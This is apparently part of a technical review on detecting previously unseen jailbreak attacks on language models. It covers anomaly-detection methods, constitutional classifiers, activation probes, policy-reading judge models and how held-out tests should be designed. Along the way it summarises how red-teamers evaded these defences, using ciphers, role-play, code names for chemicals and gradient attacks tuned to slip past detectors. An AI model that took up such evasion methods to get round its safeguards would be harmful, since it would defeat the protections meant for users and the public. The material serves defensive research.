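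A method that uses no jailbreak prompts still has to guess whether high or low scores are suspicious, and it can guess wrong. Cipher prompts had lower perplexity than benign ones, and AutoDAN made Vicuna more confident when FJD's instruction was missing. Gradient Cuff's very low accuracy on Mistral 7B in Lin and colleagues' comparison looks like a similar reversal. A few attack samples would reveal the mistake, but without them a developer can check the guess only on plain harmful requests. The model refuses most of those, so they may not show how the score behaves when a jailbreak succeeds.

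## Can a detector flag whatever differs from normal prompts?

A developer can model ordinary prompts and flag anything unlike them, an approach called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. It requires no attack examples, because benign prompts are enough to fit the model and set the threshold. The developer also does not need to guess how an attack will change a score, because the detector can catch deviations in either direction, such as the unusually low perplexity of Cipher prompts.

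A detector that flags unusual prompts can flag harmless ones. A question in a rare language, a page of program code or a long contract can differ greatly from the normal prompts the developer collected. The detector can also miss a harmful request in fluent English, because such a request can closely resemble those prompts.

### Measuring distance from normal prompts

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

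D(x) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the prompt's feature vector, μ is the average feature vector of benign prompts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, D combines how many standard deviations each feature is from its average. Another common score is the distance to the nearest benign prompts.

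Suppose the publisher of the crime novel measures two features of ordinary questions to its chatbot. They average 15 words with a standard deviation of 10, and 4% of their words are missing from a list of common English words, with a standard deviation of 2%. The detector flags any prompt with a distance above 3:

| Prompt | Words | Uncommon words | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Who did it?" | 3 | 0% | 2.3 |
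| The letters to the retired detective | 200 | 4% | 18.5 |
| A harmless question in Welsh | 12 | 100% | 48.0 |
| A long passage from the novel, with a question about its meaning | 600 | 6% | 58.5 |

The detector catches the jailbreak but misses the forbidden question when someone asks it directly. It also flags two harmless prompts. Both score higher than the jailbreak, so any threshold that catches the jailbreak also flags them.

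Better features would help, but anomaly detection would still estimate only p(x | benign), the probability of a prompt among benign prompts. The best decision also depends on its probability among harmful ones, through the ratio p(x | harmful)/p(x | benign). If the Welsh question has a probability of one in a million among benign prompts and one in a billion among harmful ones, it is rare but still far more likely to be benign.

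The harm from rejecting unusual prompts depends on the service. A chatbot that only answers questions about one novel can reject them with little harm, since most are probably off topic anyway. A general assistant receives code, contracts and dozens of languages every day, so rejecting unusual prompts could block many legitimate requests.

### JailDAM and the choice of normal data

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes and retests JailDAM, a 2025 detector for models that take images as well as text. JailDAM represents each input with CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, and passes the result to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on benign inputs, so it reconstructs similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, and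 the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score.

All the benign inputs in JailDAM's evaluation come from MM-Vet-v2, a set of questions about images. The detector trains on 80% of the set (414 examples) and is tested on the other 20%. The attacks come from three other datasets, so a detector could score well just by recognising MM-Vet-v2.

The retest gives some evidence that this test is too easy. Two textbook methods trained on the same 414 examples matched or beat JailDAM's AUROC of 0.955. With hidden states from LLaVA, the protected model, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.964 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.994. Mahalanobis distance still scored 0.977 with features from FLAVA, a general image and text model, so distinguishing the attacks from the MM-Vet-v2 prompts hardly required the protected model's representation of harm.

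The researchers then added benign inputs from datasets that JailDAM had not seen, including questions about medical images:

| Benign test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-Vet-v2 only | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unseen benign datasets | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM still caught most attacks, but it now flagged about three harmless inputs for every four attacks it caught. Its AUROC also fell, meaning it got worse at ranking attacks above harmless inputs.

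The paper's remedy is to model malicious inputs as well and compare the two distances:

s(x) = distance to the nearest benign cluster − distance to the nearest malicious cluster

An unfamiliar harmless input may be far from both the normal and the malicious examples, so the two distances largely cancel out. On a more varied benchmark, adding a second autoencoder for malicious inputs raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 but only reduced its false-positive rate from 27% to 24%. The paper's own Mahalanobis version reached an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA, with a false-positive rate of 15%.

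These improved detectors are no longer zero-shot, because their malicious training data included two families of jailbreaks. They also missed multi-turn attacks until they had trained on a few examples of them.

### MTK: ranking the nearest examples

MTK, the method in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, also compares a prompt with benign and harmful examples, but its harmful examples are all plain requests, taken from three datasets including AdvBench. The benign examples are 600 ordinary instructions from Dolly and Alpaca and 200 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless.

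For each new prompt, MTK takes the last token's hidden state at every layer and sorts the reference prompts by their distance from it. It then finds the nearest benign references and averages their positions in the list. In the following example, B stands for a benign reference and H for a harmful one, and the detector uses the three nearest benign references:

| Layer | References, nearest first | Positions of the three nearest B | Average |
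| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | H B B H H B | 2, 3, 6 | 3.67 |
| 2 | H H H B H B B | 4, 6, 7 | 5.67 |
| 3 | B B H B | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 |

The lowest possible average is 2, when the three nearest references are all benign. This prompt's trajectory is (3.67, 5.67, 2.33), whereas an ordinary prompt might have (2, 2.33, 2). The real detector averages over ten benign references, so its lowest possible average is 5.5. Its trajectory has one value for every layer of the model.

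Tehabsim and colleagues write the same feature as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

where k is the number of benign references and mⱼ is the number of harmful references ahead of the j-th benign one. For layer 1 in the example, this gives 2 + (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or 3.67. The formula contains no distances. A Welsh question far from every reference can still get the lowest value if the benign references are slightly closer than the harmful ones. This protects some unusual harmless prompts from false alarms, but a strange attack can benefit in the same way.

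MTK scores the trajectory with an Isolation Forest of 500 random trees built from benign trajectories. Each tree repeatedly picks a layer and splits the trajectories at a random value for that layer. Suppose five trajectories have values of 2, 2.3, 2.6, 3 and 9 at one layer. A random split between 2 and 9 has a six in seven chance of falling between 3 and 9, which isolates the last trajectory immediately. The others take more splits to separate. A new trajectory gets a higher anomaly score if it takes fewer splits to isolate.

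The method assumes that a jailbreak prompt moves between harmful and benign neighbours as the model processes it. With AutoDAN prompts, the paper found that the pull towards harmful references was strongest around layers 16 to 20, and that the prompts drifted towards benign ones after about layer 22. But the forest flags any unusual trajectory, whether or not it follows this pattern. When Tehabsim and colleagues retested MTK, they found that it detects departures from benign trajectories rather than harm itself.

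### What MTK scored in its own tests

The paper tested MTK against ten attacks, all built from AdvBench requests. Mean AUROC was 0.940 on Llama-2 7B, 0.944 on Llama 3 8B, 0.953 on Mistral 7B and 0.923 on Vicuna 7B. MTK had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. SelfDefend, which uses GPT-3.5 as the judge, averaged about 0.85 on each model.

Detection got much worse at lower false-positive rates. Against GCG, MTK caught 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

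More reference prompts did not always help. On Llama-2 7B, mean AUROC over three attacks rose from 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600. The paper calls the effect of going beyond 800 a marginal gain, but its figures show a small loss.

One of the paper's main claims is that MTK rarely flags harmless prompts that sound harmful. With thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary benign prompts, MTK flagged 2% of OR-Bench prompts and still caught 95% of GCG attacks. Gradient Cuff flagged 12% of the OR-Bench prompts and SelfDefend 55%. But MTK had an advantage because its benign references include 200 OR-Bench prompts. When the other detectors also had OR-Bench examples, Gradient Cuff's rate fell to 8% and SelfDefend's to 26%, though Gradient Cuff then caught 85% of attacks instead of 90%. MTK still flagged the fewest OR-Bench prompts, but the test doesn't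 show how it handles sensitive-sounding prompts from an unfamiliar source. The test also excluded OR-Bench prompts that the protected model refused, which were probably the hardest for any detector that uses the model's internals.

AdvBench overlaps in a similar way, since it supplies 100 of the harmful reference prompts and the requests inside every attack. AdvBench and OR-Bench are both exceptions to the paper's claim that its reference and test prompts come from different datasets.

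### Attackers who know about MTK

The paper also tested attackers with full access to the model and the detector. They modified GCG to minimise

(1 − λ) × jailbreak loss + λ × evasion loss

where λ sets how much weight evasion gets. The rank feature has no useful gradient, because sorting changes in jumps, so the attack on MTK used distances as a substitute. It pulled the prompt's hidden states towards the benign references and away from the harmful ones.

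| Protected model | Attacks that jailbreak the model | Attacks MTK flags | Estimated share that do both: jailbreak and evade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 72% | 76% | 17% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 85% | 13% |

Tailored attacks did far better against HiddenDetect, GradSafe and two other detectors, averaging 60% on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna. Those detectors score prompts with functions that an attacker can optimise directly.

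The last column is the jailbreak rate multiplied by the share of attacks that MTK misses, which is correct only if the two are independent, and they may not be. In one version of the attack on Llama-2 that put a high weight on evasion, MTK flagged 29% of the prompts, and 21% of all the prompts jailbroke the model. The formula gives 15%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 21%.

All three evasion losses in the paper use distances in place of ranks. An attacker could instead try random changes and keep those that lower MTK's actual score, which requires no gradient. The results therefore show that MTK is harder than the other detectors to evade with gradient methods, but they don't establish a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

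### Learning to Detect: unusual signs of harm

An anomaly detector can also ignore most harmless differences if its features measure only harm. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector for models that take images and text.

They first train a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe. The training data are 100 pairs of safe and plain unsafe inputs. The unsafe texts come from AdvBench and the safe ones from GQA, a set of questions about images, and an image generator supplies a matching picture for each text. Layers where the probe is less than 90% accurate drop out. The remaining probabilities form a short vector, and an autoencoder learns to reconstruct such vectors from 320 safe inputs. The anomaly score is the squared reconstruction error:

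δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

where S is the vector of probabilities and Ŝ is its reconstruction. For example, suppose the probes at three layers give an attack probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. An autoencoder that has only seen low probabilities might reconstruct them as 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, for an error of 0.575. A safe input with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 might come back almost unchanged, with an error close to 0.

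Liang and colleagues tested five attacks, first with safe inputs from SEED-Bench and then with safe inputs from MM-Vet2:

| Protected model | Mean AUROC, SEED-Bench | Mean AUROC, MM-Vet2 | Weakest result with MM-Vet2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.9999 | 0.980 | JOOD, 0.964 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.9999 | 0.982 | MML, 0.936 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.968 | MML, 0.891 |

JOOD transforms an input into an unfamiliar form, and MML encrypts a request across the image and the text. GradSafe did better than the new method against MML on all three models when the safe inputs came from MM-Vet2, but the new method had the highest average AUROC on every model.

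The attacks were the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the safe inputs. The difference is small in AUROC but matters more once a threshold is set. Liang and colleagues chose thresholds that would flag 10% of MOAT, a third set of safe inputs. At those thresholds, the F1 scores on SEED-Bench imply that the detector caught essentially every attack and flagged about 1% to 3% of safe inputs. On MM-Vet2, the average error of safe inputs was above the threshold for all three models (0.107 against a threshold of 0.075 for LLaVA).

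A few very large errors can raise an average, so the detector wouldn't necessarily flag most MM-Vet2 inputs. The published averages and maximums imply that it would flag at least 5% to 8% of them, depending on the model, and the true share is probably much higher. The high detection rates that Liang and colleagues report at a 1% false-positive rate apply only to SEED-Bench.

In their ablation, the autoencoder used raw hidden states instead of the harm probes' probabilities, and AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, which is worse than chance. The attacks looked more normal than the safe test inputs did, so distance from the training data failed as a measure of harm. One possible reason is that the safe training images were computer-generated, so ordinary photographs may have differed from them more than the artificial images used in some attacks did.

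### Other ways to use harmful requests

Like MTK and Learning to Detect, RTV from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses plain harmful requests but no jailbreak prompts. It treats both benign prompts and plain harmful requests as normal and looks for prompts that fit neither group. RTV first finds the direction in the hidden states that separates the two groups, which it treats as the direction of refusal. At three layers and several token positions, it then measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with this direction:

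F(x) = cos(r, h(x))

Here r is the refusal direction at a given layer, and h(x) is the hidden state at that layer and position. RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare the resulting profile with both groups. Setting it up takes as few as 40 prompts.

Plain harmful requests count as normal here because the model usually refuses them on its own. A jailbreak may produce signs of refusal at some positions but not others, so it matches neither harmless requests nor plain harmful ones. An adversarial suffix, for example, affects later positions directly but earlier ones only indirectly. But a harmless request with a strange suffix could also have an unusual profile, so it is also unclear whether RTV detects harm or only unusual form.

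The detectors differ in what they treat as normal and how they use harmful data:

| Detector | Benign data used to build it | Safe inputs in its main test | Harmful data used to build it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailDAM, as retested | MM-Vet-v2 | The rest of MM-Vet-v2 | None |
| MTK | Dolly, Alpaca and OR-Bench | ToxicChat and OR-Bench | 800 plain requests |
| Learning to Detect | GQA questions with generated images | SEED-Bench | 100 plain requests with generated images |

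Only JailDAM and the two textbook methods in its retest learn from benign data alone. MTK and Learning to Detect fit their final anomaly detectors to benign data, but plain harmful requests influence the detectors' input features.

### Does the detector find attacks or a change of dataset?

We can conclude that an anomaly detector detects attacks only if its false-positive rate holds steady when the benign data change. The developer should fix the threshold and then test the detector on benign prompts from sources not used in training, including other languages, code and long documents. The developer should also report results for each source separately, because a large set of easy prompts can hide many false alarms on a smaller set.

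A second check is to test the detector on an unfamiliar benign dataset as if it were an attack. Suppose a detector trained on MM-Vet-v2 separates jailbreaks from MM-Vet-v2 with an AUROC of 0.95. If it also separates harmless medical questions from MM-Vet-v2 at 0.93, the first score is little evidence that it recognises attacks.

Neither check rules out a detector that reacts to the template. As with ALERT, that takes a test on harmless requests in the attack's templates. In an invented example, two detectors give these results:

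| Prompts | Detector A flags | Detector B flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests without a template | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests in the attack's template | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful requests in the attack's template | 95% | 90% |

Detector A would look better than B in a test with only the first and third rows. The second row shows that A mostly detects the template, while B responds to the request inside it. The main tests of MTK and Learning to Detect compare attacks with ordinary benign inputs, so their results don't show which of these two kinds of detector is being tested.

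## Can a written policy replace examples of attacks?

A developer can't collect examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet, but can list the subjects the model must not help with. This list changes slowly, while jailbreak templates change from month to month. A classifier that could identify these subjects well enough might detect them inside an unfamiliar template.

For the crime-novel chatbot, a two-line policy could forbid naming the murderer or ruling out every other suspect, and allow questions about the characters, the setting and the author's style. A language model can use these rules to generate thousands of labelled examples for training a classifier. Alternatively, a judge model can check each prompt against the rules as it arrives.

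### From rules to training data

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated training data from a written policy, which they call a constitution. One version, for chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also lists harmless subjects, such as school chemistry, common medicines and fireworks. Counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals also count as harmless, because this classifier only has to catch chemical weapons. A classifier that flagged everything that sounded criminal would therefore make many errors in training.

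The process has four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The developers expand the set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, varying the operator's instructions and applying jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
4. They add a pool of ordinary benign text and fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

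Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping the pool of ordinary benign text in both cases. Adding the examples improved detection by more than 40%. A classifier that can distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry can use a lower threshold without flagging too many benign prompts.

### Known jailbreaks in the training data

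The method is not zero-shot. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the research, confirms that the developers rewrote training examples "in the style of known jailbreaks". For an early prototype, they also had a language model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. These attacks and a similar number of benign questions made up less than 2% of the training examples. The later chemical-weapons version left them out but kept the rewriting step.

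Sharma and colleagues also used jailbreak prompts to set the thresholds, choosing the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on two sets of benign prompts.

Sharma and colleagues rewrote harmless examples as well as harmful ones, as in WildJailbreak, so a classifier trained on known templates need not learn the shortcut described earlier. But they withheld some details for security, so we don't know how evenly they spread the jailbreak styles over the harmful and harmless examples.

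Some of their rules concern the template rather than the payload. The prompt classifier has to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals, and any conversation it can't understand at all. These rules make sense for a small classifier that can't decode a message the larger model can read, but a puzzle fan who invents a secret alphabet could also set it off. The same instructions include warnings about role-play and about a cake recipe that stands for mustard gas, so even the written rules draw on some knowledge of past attacks.

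It is still unclear whether the method would work without jailbreak-style examples. Sharma and colleagues found that using more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection, but they did not separate the effect of jailbreak styles from that of translation and paraphrase.

### Results on held-out attacks

To test the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten requests with many combinations of techniques. They kept only prompts that could get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They set aside 5,681 prompts whose techniques did not appear in the rewriting step. Some of these were entirely new jailbreaks, and some targeted classifiers. In Lin and colleagues' terms, this test is closest to few-shot detection, because the classifiers had trained on other attacks.

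Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic reports that attack success fell from 86% to 4.4%, but describes the test as 10,000 synthetic prompts, so the two accounts may not cover exactly the same set. These figures include the model's own refusals, and an attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful, so they are not the classifiers' true positive rate. The test also covers many templates but only ten payloads.

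The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They wrongly flagged difficult chemistry much more often, with 26% of the chemistry questions flagged in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% in MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of detection, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at chemistry to apply the rules.

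Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 testers to attack the prototype, of whom about 183 took an active part. Each tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result shows little about a system that people could use.

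The classifiers did worse in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". These are familiar kinds of disguise, so attackers did not need to invent a new one. However, they could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack.

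### What reading the answer adds

A jailbreak template can hide a harmful request, but the answer usually has to contain the forbidden information to be useful. If the prompt disguises the request as letters to a retired detective, his reply may reminisce for three paragraphs before giving that information. A classifier that reads the reply can detect the information without understanding the letters.

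Sharma and colleagues' results support this. Their answer classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on attacks that used techniques from its training. The held-out techniques were new ways of writing prompts, but the answers they produced could still look like any other harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that these attacks made the model's answers worse and so made them look more suspicious.

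In a sample of prompts from the human testers, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. The prompt classifier cut this to 2%. Adding the answer classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, which cut the rate to 0.5%.

To spare the user the wait for a finished answer, Sharma and colleagues had the classifier give a score after every token, estimating whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training minimises

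L = λ × L_NTP + Σₛ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₛ))

where y is the label of the full answer and t₁, …, tₛ are its first s tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly, which keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets its weight.

As training proceeds, the highest score so far gradually replaces each token's own score. Scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 eventually become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the classifier is used, because the system can't undo a decision to stop.

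When the answer classifier stops an answer, the user has already read everything before that point. To measure how much harmful text gets through this way, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the full system blocked 96.7%. They cut the answers stopped by the answer classifier at the point where it would have stepped in, and 117 still contained enough to count as harmful. These make up 1.17% of the attacks, on top of the 3.3% that the system did not block at all. During the human tests, a programming error in the software around the classifier also let up to 128 tokens through after a flag, and one tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error.

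Checking answers as well as prompts gives the classifiers little extra text to process. In a sample of traffic to Claude's website, the average conversation contained 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of answer. The main drawback of checking answers is therefore that it either delays them or lets some harmful text reach the user before the classifier catches it.

### Judging the question and answer together

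An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer. Suppose the letters to the retired detective call each suspect by the name of a flower. The reply "It was the tulip, as you always suspected" identifies the murderer to the reader, but a classifier that sees only the reply has nothing to flag.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that disguised requests could get past classifiers that checked prompts and answers separately. Some attackers had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Others scattered pieces of a request through a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of GPQA questions correctly without them, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. The difference between the two disguises worried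 the researchers because attackers might find others that reduce accuracy even less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer with the prompt still in context. The prompt classifier could do this job without special training. But it is larger than the old answer classifier, so the whole system took about 50% more compute to run.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first screened traffic with a smaller exchange classifier, which passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Wrongly flagging a harmless prompt at this stage uses some extra computation but does not itself cause a refusal, so the small classifier can flag many harmless prompts. In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier.

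Human testers attacked all four systems, trying to get answers to eight questions with one jailbreak. The table counts the attacks that answered more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Relative cost of classifiers | Tester queries | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
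| One exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the ranking by robustness is based on very few attacks. If the first and last systems had the same true rate of serious attacks per query, chance alone would produce a split this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The protected model also changed between tests, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, as did some of the questions and payments. The figures are consistent with the claim that reading both sides helps, but they don't show how much.

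Most of the drop in refusals came from something other than the new design, such as better training data or different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak against either of the two-stage systems. Expert testers outside the programme found some universal jailbreaks against the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

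### A probe trained from a policy

The probe in the final system is linear, uses the protected model's hidden states from every layer and takes almost no compute to run. But its training labels can be misleading. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with a page of harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that harmless text too.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. They then weighted each position's share of the training penalty:

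wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. If three positions in a harmful exchange score −3, −2 and 4, their weights are 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for treating the first two as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on a position that wrongly gets a high score. This is useful because a single flag stops the whole answer.

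They tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by testers whose attempts were not in its training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as low as the rate for a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The probe did much better than those of Wang and colleagues, which learned from one benign and one malicious dataset. This suggests that narrow training data caused much of their probes' poor results, though the two studies also used different models and numbers of layers. The probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

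The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the total extra computation was roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

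### When the rules change

A written policy makes it easier to change what a classifier forbids. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, has classifiers that send flagged requests to a less capable model, Opus 5. At launch, they flagged almost every question about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the written policy, called a constitution, to cover benign uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement contains no detection rates for disguised ones.

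Some requests are hard to classify by their content. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic defines four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Tasks such as testing a company's defences fall in between. The text of such a request rarely shows whether the person has permission, even if the classifier can recognise the request inside a jailbreak template. Anthropic blocks the riskier of these tasks. It also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, accepting more false positives.

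These classifiers have not stopped every attack either. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic reported at launch that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI safety institute had made early progress towards one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes a report from Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. Anthropic responded with an improved classifier.

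### Reading the policy at run time

A judge model that reads the policy along with each prompt can apply a new rule immediately, without retraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two such models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI trained them to reason step by step from any policy the operator supplies before labelling the text. Anyone can download them, and an operator can choose how much reasoning they do.

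The publisher of the crime novel could use a written policy without collecting any examples of attacks. If a film trailer revealed the murderer's name, the publisher could delete the rule against revealing it, and the judge would allow the question about the murderer from the next prompt on.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for the larger safeguard model and 43.2% for GPT-5. These scores look low partly because of the scoring rule. A model that judged five policies independently, with 86% accuracy on each, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The test measures how well a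 model applies several policies together, not how often it detects jailbreaks.

A trained classifier can still do better where a developer has enough data. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges this for some complex risks, and that a reasoning model can need too much time and computation to check everything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where label quality matters more than speed.

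Sharma and colleagues had earlier compared the two approaches with a different judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it written instructions and had it classify prompts and answers without examples, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples. Their trained classifiers came from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet they stopped more attacks than any of these judges, caused fewer extra refusals and used less compute. The reasoning judge generated an average of 233 tokens about each prompt and 250 about each answer, which together is about 80% of the length of the average answer to the user. The trained classifiers generated only one token for each prompt and none for each answer.

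This comparison suggests that a clear description of the forbidden content is not enough by itself. The judges and the trained classifiers both had one, but the classifiers were also trained on thousands of disguised examples. The comparison doesn't show how well a model like gpt-oss-safeguard would do, because OpenAI trained it specifically to apply policies.

An operator can reduce the cost of a reasoning judge by sending it only some of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI does this with a fast classifier, which detects high-risk topics such as biology and passes those conversations to a more expensive model. But the classifier then has to detect the topic even when the prompt is disguised. If an attacker calls every chemical a food flavouring and the classifier treats the prompt as a recipe, the conversation never reaches the judge and the policy isn't applied.

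## How should detection of unseen attacks be tested?

To test a detector on unseen attacks, researchers must keep part of those attacks out of its training. They might hold out only the requests, one template, or an entire attack family. A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another, so readers need to know which part was held out to interpret its score.

### What a test can hold out

Suppose the publisher of the crime novel trains a detector on many versions of the letters to the retired detective, each asking who the murderer is. The publisher could then test it in five ways:

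| Held out | Example of a test prompt | What success shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payload | The same letters, asking which alibi is false | The detector has not just memorised the requests | Whether it recognises anything except the template |
| Template from a known family | A new role-play with the author's ghost | It does not need one template's exact wording | Whether it can handle attacks other than role-play |
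| Attack family | The question in a cipher | It uses something that both kinds of attack share | Whether that is harm or just an odd form |
| Later period | Whatever readers send next month | It copes with that month's mix of old and new attacks | How it does on the new ones alone |
| Dataset | Attacks on another publisher's chatbot | It does not depend on the format of one collection | Whether the attacks are of a new kind |

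Randomly splitting one collection often tests only new payloads, because copies of popular templates end up in both the training and test sets. *WildChat* (2024), which describes the log of chatbot conversations used in several of these tests, found that many users' jailbreak prompts were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

A zero-shot detector hasn't trained on any jailbreak templates, but it has trained on plain harmful requests, and the test may disguise those same requests. Lin and colleagues' formal definition of the task doesn't rule this out. For example, AdvBench is a source of both MTK's reference prompts and its test attacks. A detector could do well on such a test by recognising a familiar request, so a zero-shot test should also use harmful requests that the detector hasn't seen.

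A test on attacks from a later period comes closest to an operator's real situation, but the dates can be misleading. Piet and colleagues dated each JailbreakChat template from the day its votes peaked, so a template that counts as new may already have been circulating for weeks. Their detector was a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which came out in 2024, after all the attacks in the dataset, so its general training text may have included some of the later templates it was tested on. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on prompt-injection detectors, describes it as almost certain that modern detectors' underlying models were trained on the well-known public attack datasets. It proposes testing on attacks written after the model's training data ends.

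### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin also used the 18 datasets mentioned earlier to measure how much a probe's score depends on the type of test. Fomin divided the prompts at random into five parts, trained probes on four and tested them on the fifth. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996. Holding out one dataset at a time instead lowered it to 0.912. On three other models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

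The random split was easier because the datasets differ so much. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the hidden states alone 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. This shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because a 12.5-point gap in accuracy remained on five datasets that contain both classes.

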